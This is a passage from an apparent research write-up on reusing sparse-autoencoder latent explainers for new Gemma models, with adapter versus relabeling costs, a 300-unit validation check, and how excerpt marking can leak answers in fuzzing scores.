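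If the SAE belongs to a new Gemma 3 model, an adapter is the obvious candidate. On Gemma 3 4B, the 27B explainer with an adapter agreed with the reference on 32.8% of latents in the main test set, compared with 32.9% for a native explainer trained on 12,000 labels. The adapter was 2.5 to 3 points behind on the other two sets, so there it was equivalent to somewhat fewer than 12,000 labels. A dictionary of 65,000 latents might not contain 12,000 usable ones. At the rate found for layer 31, it would have about 7,500.

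An adapter reduces the need for new labels but doesn't save computation. Meng and colleagues trained theirs for 5,000 steps of 8,192 pairs, which meant running about 41 million tokens through both the small model and the 27B model. Paulo and colleagues collected their exemplars by running 10 million tokens through one model. For a single dictionary, relabeling probably takes less computation. An adapter becomes worthwhile when several dictionaries describe the same layer, because it translates directions from all of them.

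No published adapter handles SAE latents for a new model from another family, so researchers would be wise to relabel. Training a new explainer is worthwhile only if more dictionaries will follow, because the first 1,500 usable labels could require describing 13,000 latents, a fifth of the dictionary, and describing the remaining 52,000 the same way would cost at most about $140 at the GPT-4o-mini prices above. Researchers who do train one should start from a copy of the new subject model, since a mismatched backbone does worst when labels are scarce.

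### A check before reuse

A test on a few hundred units can show whether an existing explainer is good enough for a new setting.

1. Draw about 300 units at random from the whole dictionary, including those without a clear pattern. If an adapter is involved, leave out any units that helped to select it.
2. Collect exemplars for each unit and divide them into two parts. Write a new label from one part with a general-purpose model, and keep the other for testing.
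3. Prepare three more descriptions of each unit: the explainer's, the label of the nearest unit in the explainer's training set, and, as a control for style, the explainer's description of some other unit in the sample.
4. Give a scoring model each description with the same test excerpts, half of them inactive, and measure how well it predicts where the unit is active.

For a different subject model, the nearest-neighbor search has to use the translated directions.

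Some units will yield too few exemplars. In Paulo and colleagues' 10-million-token sample, 15% of the latents in a large Gemma 2 9B dictionary were never active when the text was split into 256-token pieces. Only 5% were never active with 1,024-token pieces, the length used to train the SAE. Longer excerpts are therefore a better first remedy than more text. Reporting how many units were dropped is also worthwhile, because the explainer will still describe them and those descriptions will be untested.

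Detection and fuzzing complement each other. Paulo and colleagues compared scores with human ratings for 81 descriptions and found a rank correlation of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But fuzzing can give a high score to a description that names the right token but leaves out the necessary context. Detection is more likely to expose this error. At their prices for Llama 70B, running both tests on four descriptions for each of 300 units would cost about $15.

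The way researchers cut and mark excerpts can reveal the answers to a fuzzing test. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia. The active excerpts were 17 tokens long and centered on the strongest activation. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive excerpts) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, but a rule that only counted marks, and so depended less on the reconstruction, still reached 0.969.

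The language models don't seem to have relied on the middle token, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. A scorer trained on such excerpts is more likely to learn to rely on it. Chen trained a small scorer that lost 63% of its score on excerpts cut at random positions. The same network trained without descriptions reached 83% of the original's score on held-out excerpts of the usual kind.

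Cutting excerpts at random positions from ordinary text avoids the middle-token problem. On such excerpts for 49 latents, an open 8B simulator had a correlation of 0.194 when given the real descriptions and 0.019 when given shuffled ones, so its score depended on the description. For fuzzing, the inactive excerpts also need the same number of marks, in the same positions, as the active ones.

The check doesn't require a native explainer, because the new labels can replace it in the formula for retained performance, with the nearest-neighbor score as the floor. In a hypothetical case where the new labels predict activity correctly 80% of the time, the explainer 74% and the nearest neighbors 66%, retained performance is (74 − 66)/(80 − 66), or 0.57. The explainer then does more than repeat old labels, but relabeling would give better descriptions, and fine-tuning on the new dictionary might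 too. If the new labels do no better than the nearest neighbors, researchers should examine the units or the labels before retraining the explainer.
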